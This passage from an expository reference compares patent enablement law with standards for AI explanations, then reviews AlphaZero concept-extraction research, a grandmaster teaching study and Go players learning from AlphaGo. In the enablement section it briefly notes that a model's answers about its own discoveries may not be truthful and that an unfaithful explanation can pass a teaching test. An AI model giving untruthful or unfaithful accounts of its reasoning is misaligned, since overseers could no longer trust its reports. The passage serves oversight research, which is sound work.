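How much an inventor must teach depends on what the reader can already do, and AI tools could change that a great deal. In its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the USPTO asked whether the "person" in the legal test must be human, and summarized earlier comments without taking a position. Some commenters thought AI could not affect the test because machines are not persons. Others expected widely available tools to raise the ordinary level of skill, as earlier technologies had, and some warned that AI had not yet spread to every field.

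Inventors may be able to teach less if the skilled person has such tools. If a program in ordinary use had reliably predicted from an antibody's sequence whether it would block PCSK9, Amgen's readers could have found new members of the class without testing each one. But US judges use the same hypothetical person to decide whether an invention was obvious, so an applicant who relies on the reader's tools to fill gaps in the specification weakens the case that the invention was not obvious. A reader who could find the antibodies from a sparse description might also have found them without any description, and then Amgen could not have patented them.

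Tools also fill only some gaps in a disclosure. The owner in T 1669/21 argued that building a suitable model had become common knowledge, but that knowledge did not help readers decide which measurements to feed into the model. The US rule that applicants must supply the new part of an invention themselves has a similar effect. An inventor could not defend omitting a method by suggesting that readers ask a chatbot, unless such tools could already supply it reliably.

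The USPTO raised a related problem about publications. Patent law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant literature, and that an invention described in a publication works. AI systems can produce huge numbers of technical disclosures that no human has checked or read. If both presumptions apply to these disclosures, a discovery could become part of what the skilled person knows before any actual person has learned it.

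### Depositing what words cannot describe

Biologists ran into a limit on written disclosure long before AI developers did. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the inventors had found antibiotics made by a new microorganism. They could explain how to grow the microorganism, but not how a reader could find it in nature, so they deposited a culture with a US government collection. A US appeals court accepted this as part of an enabling disclosure. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a single deposit with a recognised collection can support patent applications in all member countries, and the collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years.

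The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, raised the possibility of a similar deposit system for algorithms in a 2020 issues paper. The obvious deposit for a trained model is its weights, along with the code needed to run it. A digital copy is exact, and readers who have it don't need to repeat the training. The applicant in T 0161/18 could have given readers a working network for converting pressure curves, even if they found the description of its training inadequate.

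But depositing one network would not have supported a claim to every network trained for the same purpose. Jack Wands had deposited a cell line that made one suitable antibody, and the dispute in his case was about the others, which readers had to make themselves. Depositing training data might support a broader claim, since readers could train different models on it and see which choices mattered. They would also need the training procedure, and depositing medical data would raise privacy problems.

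Access to models would be harder to arrange than access to microbes. A laboratory can grow more of a culture from a small sample, but a large model may need expensive computers every time someone uses it. Some models are also dangerous to release. European rules let applicants restrict a biological sample to an independent expert until the patent is granted, and access to a collection of models might be restricted in a similar way for longer.

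A deposit of either kind provides a capability without an explanation. The owner of a copied network can get an answer for each new patient without ever learning to get it any other way, just as the owner of a chess endgame database can look up the best move. But researchers can study a copied network's activations and test ideas about what it has learned, which they can't do with a written result alone.

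### Enablement as a standard for explanations

The following comparison is this reference's own analysis of how much of the above could help an overseer judge an explanation of what an AI system has found.

Whether a patent disclosure is adequate depends on what a particular kind of reader can do with it. An explanation also needs a specified reader. Nielsen's account of the h-pawn attack is useful to a strong chess player but may be useless to a beginner, who cannot yet exploit a trapped bishop. Researchers can test an explanation on real people, as Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires. This improves on patent law, where the skilled person is imaginary and judges have to infer from evidence what that person could do.

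The test should also specify what tools the reader has. A doctor who can consult the model may apply its explanation perfectly by asking the model about every patient. This may be good enough for treating patients, but it gives the doctor no independent way to notice when the model is wrong.

The rule on full scope also works well for AI explanations. If developers say that an explanation covers all cases of a disease, readers should be able to apply it to unusual cases as well as those that resemble the teaching examples. *Sitrick* is a warning here, because a method that worked in games did not work in films. If readers fail on the unusual cases, developers can improve the explanation or claim that it covers fewer cases.

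An overseer can also ask how much trial and error the explanation leaves to its reader. The sample solutions John Roycroft studied helped him learn the ending of two bishops against a knight, but he still had to do much of the work of finding the patterns himself. Using the *Wands* factors, an overseer could compare such work with what is normal for that kind of reader. A teaching experiment would also need a numerical measure, which the factors don't provide, such as how many practice cases the reader needs or how often the reader must return to the model.

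Other parts of patent law fit AI inventions badly because they assume a human inventor who can describe the invention and whom lawyers can question in court, as they questioned Wyeth's inventor. The person who writes up a model's discovery may know no more about it than the reader does. Asking the model does not solve this, because its answers may not be truthful.

Patent law also has strong enforcement. Companies such as Hitachi Zosen Inova have a commercial reason to search for gaps in a rival's disclosure, and an inventor who taught too little can lose the patent. A developer loses nothing comparable when an explanation fails to teach people, unless an overseer makes approval of the system depend on whether people learn from it. The board would not let Ebara's later example make up for what the patent lacked, which discourages inventors from claiming first and working out the details afterwards.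 There is less reason to copy this rule for AI explanations, because a better explanation is useful even when it comes late.

The most serious mismatch is that patent law does not require an inventor to explain why an invention works. This does little harm when people follow a working recipe under familiar conditions, but an overseer often wants an explanation in order to predict what a model will do under unfamiliar ones. That requires an explanation that is faithful to how the model reached its answers. Passing an enablement test doesn't show this, because readers can get every new case in the test right using an unfaithful explanation.

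## How chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is useful for studying the concepts a neural network learns because it was trained without human games. Any human chess concept found in it must have come from self-play, and it may also have learned concepts that human players lack.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any chess position, the network produces a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which predicts the game's result. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly following a promising line, evaluating the position at its end with the network, and using that evaluation to choose which line to follow next. The search visits good moves more often, so AlphaZero's final choice can differ from the move the network initially rated most probable.

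The network starts with random weights. It plays games against itself, and training then moves its policy closer to the move probabilities from the search and its value estimates closer to the actual results. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better training data.

### The human concepts inside it

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for concepts that chess players would recognise. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games using measures built into Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer of AlphaZero's network, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at different stages of training.

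The probes found many of these concepts, at least in part. Their accuracy was usually low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. Material became important first, followed by mobility and king safety. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from piece counts alone, the weights approached the textbook piece values after 128,000 steps. Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between successive versions, before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material, while later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the king.

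Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from AlphaZero as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues suggested that the later layers might be either turning known concepts into a choice of move or computing something outside the list of concepts.

### Finding a vector without a label

Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 study, searched those later layers for new concepts. They used AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play in place of the labels an ordinary probe needs.

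Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) first collected positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle late in training. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's preprint, describes 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from a variety of openings. The researchers kept the 3,974 positions in which the final version and an earlier one preferred different moves. The earlier version was 75 points weaker on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 0.61 points per game against it, although the preprint gives 0.68.

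For each position, the search supplies a chosen line, which AlphaZero considers best, and several worse lines with clearly lower values or fewer visits. The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers the chosen line because some concept is more strongly present in it. Write z⁺ₜ for a layer's activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for the activations at the same step of a worse line that departs at step j. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

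minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and departure point j

The product v·z multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds the results, so it measures how far the activations point along v. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small tends to make most entries zero, which is a practical way of looking for the sparsest vector. Schut and colleagues want a sparse vector because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

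As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. Both products are then zero, so the condition holds, and no vector is smaller. A working version must exclude this solution, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher.

The following example uses that margin and invented numbers. The layer has only three activations, and each line has two steps.

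| Step | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 3, 5) | (2, 2, 3) | (−1, 1, 2) |

The two conditions are v₁ − v₂ + 2v₃ ≥ 1 and −v₁ + v₂ + 2v₃ ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4v₃ ≥ 2, so v₃ must be at least 0.5. The vectors (0, 0, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5) both meet the conditions, but the first is the answer because its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 2.5. Only the third activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps.

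Suppose the search also rejected a line that shares the first step but departs at the second, where its activations are (1, 1, 5). The third activation is as high as in the chosen line, so it cannot be the whole reason for AlphaZero's choice. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (0, 2, 0), which adds the condition 2v₂ ≥ 1 and changes the answer to (0, 0.5, 0.75). Schut and colleagues include worse lines that depart at several points because each one rules out some vectors that fit by accident.

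Accidental fits are a serious problem at full scale. The searched layers have 16,384 activations, but lines ten steps deep from one starting position give only a few dozen conditions, so a vector might fit that position and no other. It might also track only how well the player is doing, since the line AlphaZero chooses has, by definition, the higher expected result.

### Where to look and what to keep

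To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they computed the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions they span.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
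| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last one in the main body of the network, and layer 23 is in the part that produces the policy. AlphaZero's games covered 412 more directions at layer 19 (about 5%) and 227 more at layer 23 (about 3%). The input rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, so more varied positions do not explain the difference. But a direction is not necessarily a concept, and the rank served mainly to show where a search for concepts might succeed.

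The researchers first filtered the vectors themselves for teachability. For each vector v, they went through more positions from AlphaZero's games and kept those in which the chosen line again scored at least as high along v as a worse line at every step. These positions are the concept's prototypes. In one of them, most players would play Rxh5, continuing on the side of the board where Black's king is. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 to regroup its pieces on the other side.

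The researchers used the final version of AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier version as the student. For each concept, they chose the latest version that preferred the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They split the prototypes at random into two sets. They trained the student on one set to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's, then used the other to count how often the student and teacher preferred the same move. For comparison, they trained other students on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games.

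Students trained on prototypes improved significantly more than the comparison students. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach. They also did better than the comparison students on ordinary positions, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being better training material regardless of the concept they share.

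This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it does not mean that students tried and failed to learn all of those concepts.

The second filter is novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basis vectors from the activations for AlphaZero's games and another from those for human games. They then rebuilt v as well as possible from k vectors of each set and measured the squared error that remained:

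novelty score = error with the human basis − error with AlphaZero's basis

In an invented example with k = 1, suppose v is (3, 4), the human basis vector is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The best human reconstruction of v is (3, 0), with an error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's is (0, 4), with an error of 3² = 9. The score is 16 − 9 = 7, so AlphaZero's games account for v better. An actual concept vector had to score above zero for every value of k tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both.

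The concepts that remained after filtering have no names. To find hints about their meaning, the researchers drew a graph linking concepts whose scores help predict each other across many positions. For example, one new concept was linked to space and to recapturing pieces. But according to the preprint, the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link reveals little about a concept's meaning.

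### Tests on known concepts

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled, and measured how often the conditions held for new positions. At layer 19, they held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece and 92% for the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles grouped by theme. Stockfish's concepts averaged only 76%, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Results varied widely among these concepts, with 100% for White's mobility but 30% for the endgame score for White's queens. The measures of material balance got between 60% and 80%, which fits the 2022 finding that material became harder to read from the later layers as training went on.

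The vectors needed few examples. For the pieces, about ten were often enough to come close to the accuracy from the full set.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses what a vector represents. They pushed the activations slightly in the direction of a concept vector and let the network finish choosing its move. On the themed puzzles, this could make AlphaZero find a correct move more often, and the vectors that had done best in the accuracy test helped most. Pushing too hard made the results worse: in tuning runs at layer 23, the score fell from 59 to 40 when the push was 200 times the best strength. This is good evidence that the network uses some of these vectors, but because the puzzles had human themes and known answers, it does not show that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered vectors in the same way.

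### How well the assumptions hold up

Besides assuming that concepts are linear, the method looks for a single concept behind each plan, although Schut and colleagues accept that a plan may involve several. It also assumes that concepts are sparse, so it favours vectors that rely on a few individual neurons. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this last assumption in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They asked three players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistently various units inside Leela Chess Zero responded to the same thing. Individual neurons averaged 2.05, while one kind of feature extracted by sparse decomposition averaged 4.15. Such features can draw on many neurons. If AlphaZero also spreads its concepts across many neurons, the smallest vector that fits may capture only part of a concept. The comparison is indirect, though,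 because Leela now uses a different network design.

The student network is a poor substitute for a person because it has the same design as its teacher and went through an earlier form of the same training. It might easily learn a concept that a grandmaster could not. The filter is better at discarding useless vectors than at predicting what people can learn.

The 20% rule considers only the student's moves, so the student may already have the concept. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what human players of a given rating would do. They chose positions in which it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, which varied little with the rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised the share of best moves at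 the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network already had most of the information it needed but was not using it to choose moves.

Maia-2 learned to imitate weak players, whereas an early version of AlphaZero is itself weaker than the final one. The 2022 study also found that some concepts emerge only during training. Still, a student that improves quickly may already represent a concept and only be learning when to apply it. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes a similar point about human players, who may know an idea and see it on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line.

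The novelty score is the weakest part of the method. Its human basis comes from AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games, so it reflects which positions grandmasters reach and not what they understand. The score could count an idea as novel because it rarely comes up, even if grandmasters know it. It could also count a concept as human because a position in a human game allowed a strong plan based on it, even if both players missed the plan. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games, which may give AlphaZero's basis an advantage for any concept, and even a tiny advantage is enough for a vector to pass. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective. Better evidence has to come from people, and the researchers went on to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom improved.

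### Later studies of chess networks

In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the vector method to a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Their vectors were right 77% to 86% of the time in standard chess and 71% to 77% of the time in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. With simpler probes, accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

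Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. This is possible, but late layers also have to prepare a move, and may discard or rearrange information that is no longer needed. The decline also doesn't appear in every network. The probes for Maia-2 were equally accurate after both of its main blocks, and AlphaZero's vectors for the Strategic Test Suite, the source of the study's standard positions, still performed well at layer 19. The Chess960 result is based on only 40 positions per concept.

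Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, also compared pairs of game trajectories to find the concepts behind a network's plans. McGrath and colleagues had already seen signs that AlphaZero's network looks ahead even without the search. Their probe for Stockfish's overall score made 12 extreme errors in White's favour, all in positions where White could capture Black's queen during an exchange, so the network had apparently counted the capture already. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela's network had also learned to look ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead when the network picks its move. A concept found in a network's calculations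 may therefore have little effect on the moves it plays.

Lin and colleagues trace influence through the whole of Leela's network. They weaken one feature at a time and record how this changes later features and the probability of a move. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. Without search, Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmating move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of White's pawn on g2.

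This comes closer to a faithful explanation than a concept vector does, because it follows the computation behind a particular move. It is less suited to finding new knowledge. To confirm a feature's meaning, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for it, such as "the opponent's knight is on this square", and checked how often the feature matched the rule. That works only for concepts people can already define, those in M ∩ H.

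## What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts

After showing that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the selected concepts from their prototypes, Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters could too. All four held or had held a world championship title. According to the Lichess blog post on the study, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, although the published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had helped to study AlphaZero's chess in 2022, so at least one of the four already knew its style.

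The experiment had three phases:

1. Each player solved a set of puzzles, giving a move and a summary of the thinking behind it.
2. The players studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves and the continuations from its search.
3. They solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the set before the study phase or the set after it. The players worked at home and had two hours for each set and one hour for the study phase. A player with three concepts had 12 puzzles per set, which left about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five minutes to study it. No two players had the same concepts, because the researchers could not tell in advance which concepts people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

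The lesson contained no verbal explanation because Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors that written descriptions can introduce. Chess coaches often teach through themed puzzles anyway, but they usually tell the student the theme, whereas these players were never told which puzzles belonged together.

### The scores

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

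| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives player 4's final score as 44%, which is consistent with 7 out of 16, but the published table lists 7 out of 15. The totals in the last row and the figures that follow were calculated for this report.

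If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain would run from about 4 to 40 percentage points. Player 1 supplied 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. All four players improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to improve or get worse.

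The results by concept are similar. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if someone repeated the study with other concepts, and 0.12 is too small for these results. Even if the gains and losses varied as little as the totals allow, it would be about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, which is reasonable evidence that the players did better after the lesson, but considerably weaker evidence than the published standard error implies.

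### A sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one puzzle, the grandmaster, playing White, chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on a good square near the centre, as beginners learn to do. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, where Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. It has taken two moves to get there instead of one, but Black has also used a move, and the pawn cannot go back to h7.

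The pawn's position matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, moving the king to that side of the board. The players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves another knight out of the way of a bishop, which now attacks the queen. White captures the knight with a pawn, although most players would save the queen. Black takes the queen, and White captures the bishop in return. By the usual piece values, White has given up 9 points for 6.

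The sacrifice doesn't give White an immediate checkmate, and White continues to develop pieces. But the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, and White has the better position. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. Lichess adds a less dramatic reason for 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position, but this plan is weaker once Black has played h6.

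In another puzzle for the same concept, White's king is on b1, behind a pawn that most players would leave in place to protect it. AlphaZero begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later it pushes the pawn to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check, but AlphaZero ends up with the better position. After seeing this line, the grandmaster explained that 21.Qd2 stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for the later push. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the plan of pushing the b-pawn "not natural".

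The player had missed both ideas before the lesson. Their score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four, and Schut and colleagues present the concept as an example of one that people can learn. The player's comments show that they understood AlphaZero's plan in the second puzzle. The score is weaker evidence, because two correct answers placed at random among eight puzzles would both fall in the last four about 21% of the time.

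### Space above material

The preprint also describes a concept that the grandmaster who studied it did not learn, in which AlphaZero values space above material. Material is the total value of a player's pieces. Space is the territory that a player's pawns and pieces control, and a player with little space has trouble moving pieces to where they are needed. AlphaZero plays 33.g4 in one puzzle and 18.a4 in another, both of which advance a white pawn near the edge of the board.

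Such a move is hard to judge because a player can count a lost pawn immediately, while extra space is worth something only if the player later finds a way to use it. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which considerations matter in a given position, and that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material. This may explain why the player did not learn the concept, but it does not explain why another player improved on the concept involving a queen sacrifice, which gives up more material. The sacrifice may be easier to accept because it comes with a concrete sequence of moves that a grandmaster can check. With only four puzzles before and four after, though, the difference between the two concepts could also be luck.

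### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no comparison group that spent the same hour on ordinary puzzles, or on AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts, so it is unclear how much of the players' improvement came from the concepts. The researchers did make that comparison for the student networks.

Another possible explanation is that the players learned what kind of answer to expect. In the study phase, they saw that they had answered 39 of 52 puzzles incorrectly and that the correct move was often quiet and strange. A player could then do better on the next set by distrusting the natural move and looking harder at their second choice. This would work on these puzzles because the researchers had looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed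 the players to look for counterintuitive ideas. They reply that top players routinely look for such ideas and are arguably less susceptible to priming than weaker players. That is plausible for chess in general, but even a world champion doesn't normally know that a position comes from a set chosen this way.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows how much the choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion. The researchers taught online volunteers two basic tactics, the fork and the pin. When volunteers made a mistake in practice, one group saw only the best move. A second group also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a real one, such as that the move attacks the king and rook at once. On later test puzzles without hints, the group given real explanations scored significantly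 higher than the group given empty ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a measure that rewards speed and accuracy). But it did not score significantly higher than the group that saw only the best moves (0.110). The groups' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. The volunteers were far weaker than grandmasters, and the researchers discarded many unfinished or careless attempts.

The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference, but four puzzles per concept are too few to guarantee equal difficulty. Schut and colleagues list varying difficulty as one possible influence on the scores, along with overthinking, which could have lowered them.

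Players could also lose a point for a move nearly as good as AlphaZero's, because the researchers did not select puzzles by how much better AlphaZero's move was than the alternatives. The best move for AlphaZero may also not be the best move for a person. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engine evaluations often have limited practical value, because a player can benefit from them only by playing a precise series of further moves. A grandmaster who declines to give up a pawn for space may have judged correctly what would happen over the board. Schut and colleagues themselves point out that AlphaZero is trained to play optimally, while people play to beat opponents who have limited skill, time and energy.

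According to the Lichess post, players may know an idea but miscalculate it. This is a good objection to calling the concepts unique to machines, but it explains the players' improvement less well, because one hour of study would hardly make a world champion better at calculation. The hour could, however, have taught the players to spend more time on sacrifices they would usually dismiss.

Nobody measured whether the players used the ideas in later games, where no one tells them that a position contains something to find.

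Schut and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in the abstract, describe it as a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. But they also write that it shows "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". The experiment does show that strong players can follow AlphaZero's plans, find them interesting and then choose its moves more often. It remains open whether the players learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted.

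### A concept or a feel for AlphaZero's choices

A player who has learned a concept might be able to state it, or might only have a better sense of which move AlphaZero will choose. The study's design favoured learning to anticipate moves, because players received puzzles for three or four concepts without labels and had to work out which examples belonged to a concept before they could define it.

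The researchers themselves found the concepts hard to put into words. They describe the one behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and preventive aims, often while improving the placement of one's pieces. Many good chess plans fit this description. They admit that what the two examples have in common is "perhaps not immediately clear". The grandmaster's comments on 21.Qd2 are much more specific, but they explain that move in that position and would not help someone recognise another example of the concept.

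People can learn a machine's strategy from demonstrations alone if the strategy is simple enough. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach the most valuable links. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human groups discovered it. In other groups, some of the first players were machines that had learned the strategy in about five minutes of training. Later participants could watch a player from the previous generation, copy the moves and then try for themselves. They then used the strategy on networks they had never seen, and in 9 of these 15 groups it lasted through four generations of learners. When asked for a written account,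 about 30% to 50% of the participants in each generation of these groups mentioned accepting losses on purpose.

This experiment has the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked, and it measures what people did separately from what they could put into words. But its strategy can be stated in one sentence and quickly earns visibly more points. In pilot experiments, participants could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of actions. The idea behind 9.Bg5 may be more like those strategies, because its value depends on finding the queen sacrifice four moves later.

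Naming a concept would not be enough either. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave language models chess puzzles with different kinds of help and used an engine to estimate the solver's chance of winning from the final position. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.62 without help, 0.61 with the names of the relevant concepts, and 0.85 with the engine's recommended moves and replies. Fuller descriptions helped people. Thirty students averaged 0.44 without a description, 0.53 with one from a chess manual, and 0.51 with one that o3 had written from the engine's analysis. The students had the descriptions in front of them as they played, so their higher scores don't show that they learned anything.

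A better feel for AlphaZero's choices may be enough for a chess player, but an overseer would also need to understand them, because someone with only a feel for a system's choices may repeat its mistakes. Someone who understands 9.Bg5 should be able to say when the move is pointless, for example when Black will castle on the other side of the board.

### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other players, but several later projects have worked on related problems. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that few researchers have tried to use superhuman chess models to teach people. They used 1.5 billion puzzle attempts on Chess.com to train a system that chooses puzzles for learners. They estimate from past data that it would help beginners more than the site's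 own method, but they did not test it on new students. Other work has focused on putting an engine's reasons into words. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, which joins a Leela chess network to a language model to play at grandmaster level and justify its moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) also produces explanations in ordinary language.

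A decisive experiment is feasible, because there were 1,899 grandmasters in October 2026 and Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used. They withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. The proposed design below is original to this reference.

Strong players would be divided at random into groups that study for the same length of time:

- One group studies prototypes of several AlphaZero concepts, with AlphaZero's lines.
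- Another studies equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that share no concept, also with its lines.
- A third studies ordinary puzzles from human games.
- A fourth studies the same prototypes as the first group, with labels and a written description of each concept.

Every player would take a test before and after the lesson. Half would get one set of puzzles first and half the other, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. Each test would also include concepts the player had not studied. If players improve equally on studied and unstudied concepts, they have probably learned something general about AlphaZero's style. If they improve more on the studied concepts than the group that saw unrelated AlphaZero positions, that would be evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught.

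The researchers would score each move by how much it worsens the player's position, giving full credit to equally good alternatives. Judges of the written reasoning would not know which group or phase it came from. The tests should include positions that look like the prototypes but where the typical move is a mistake, such as one where a bishop move provokes a harmless pawn advance. Players could also sort unseen positions by concept and write a description of the concept for a colleague who has not had the lesson. If the colleague also improves, the player has learned something that can be put into words.

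Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasts. The players could then play out several positions against opponents of their own strength, without any hint that a position contains a special idea. This would show whether the concepts help people win points or only lead them to agree with AlphaZero more often.

The groups would have to be much larger than four. Suppose that half of the original 22-point gain came from the concepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need about 310 answers from each, or 26 players solving 12 puzzles apiece. In practice they would need more, because players differ in skill and answers from the same player are not independent. If too few grandmasters agreed to take part, the researchers could add weaker masters, but those players might need different lessons. *Improving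 Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studied when a suggested move helps a player most. For weaker players, it often helped most when the opponent's king was exposed. This was not the case for stronger players, possibly because they already know how to finish such an attack.

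## How professional Go players learned from superhuman programs

Unlike the four chess grandmasters, professional Go players learned from superhuman programs without anyone extracting concepts for them. At first they had only the programs' moves, and from 2017 they could also see the programs' estimates of who was winning.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

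### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge. With move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line, a move called a shoulder hit. Players traditionally made shoulder hits one line lower, against stones on the third line, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent build solid territory along the fourth. Most professionals would not have considered the move.

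AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play move 37. It put the chance at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, but its search preferred the move anyway. Lee took unusually long to reply, but one professional commentator called his answer "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. The game's result is therefore weak evidence of how much move 37 was worth, and AlphaGo gave no reason for playing it.

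In 2017 Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go".

### Seventy years of professional moves

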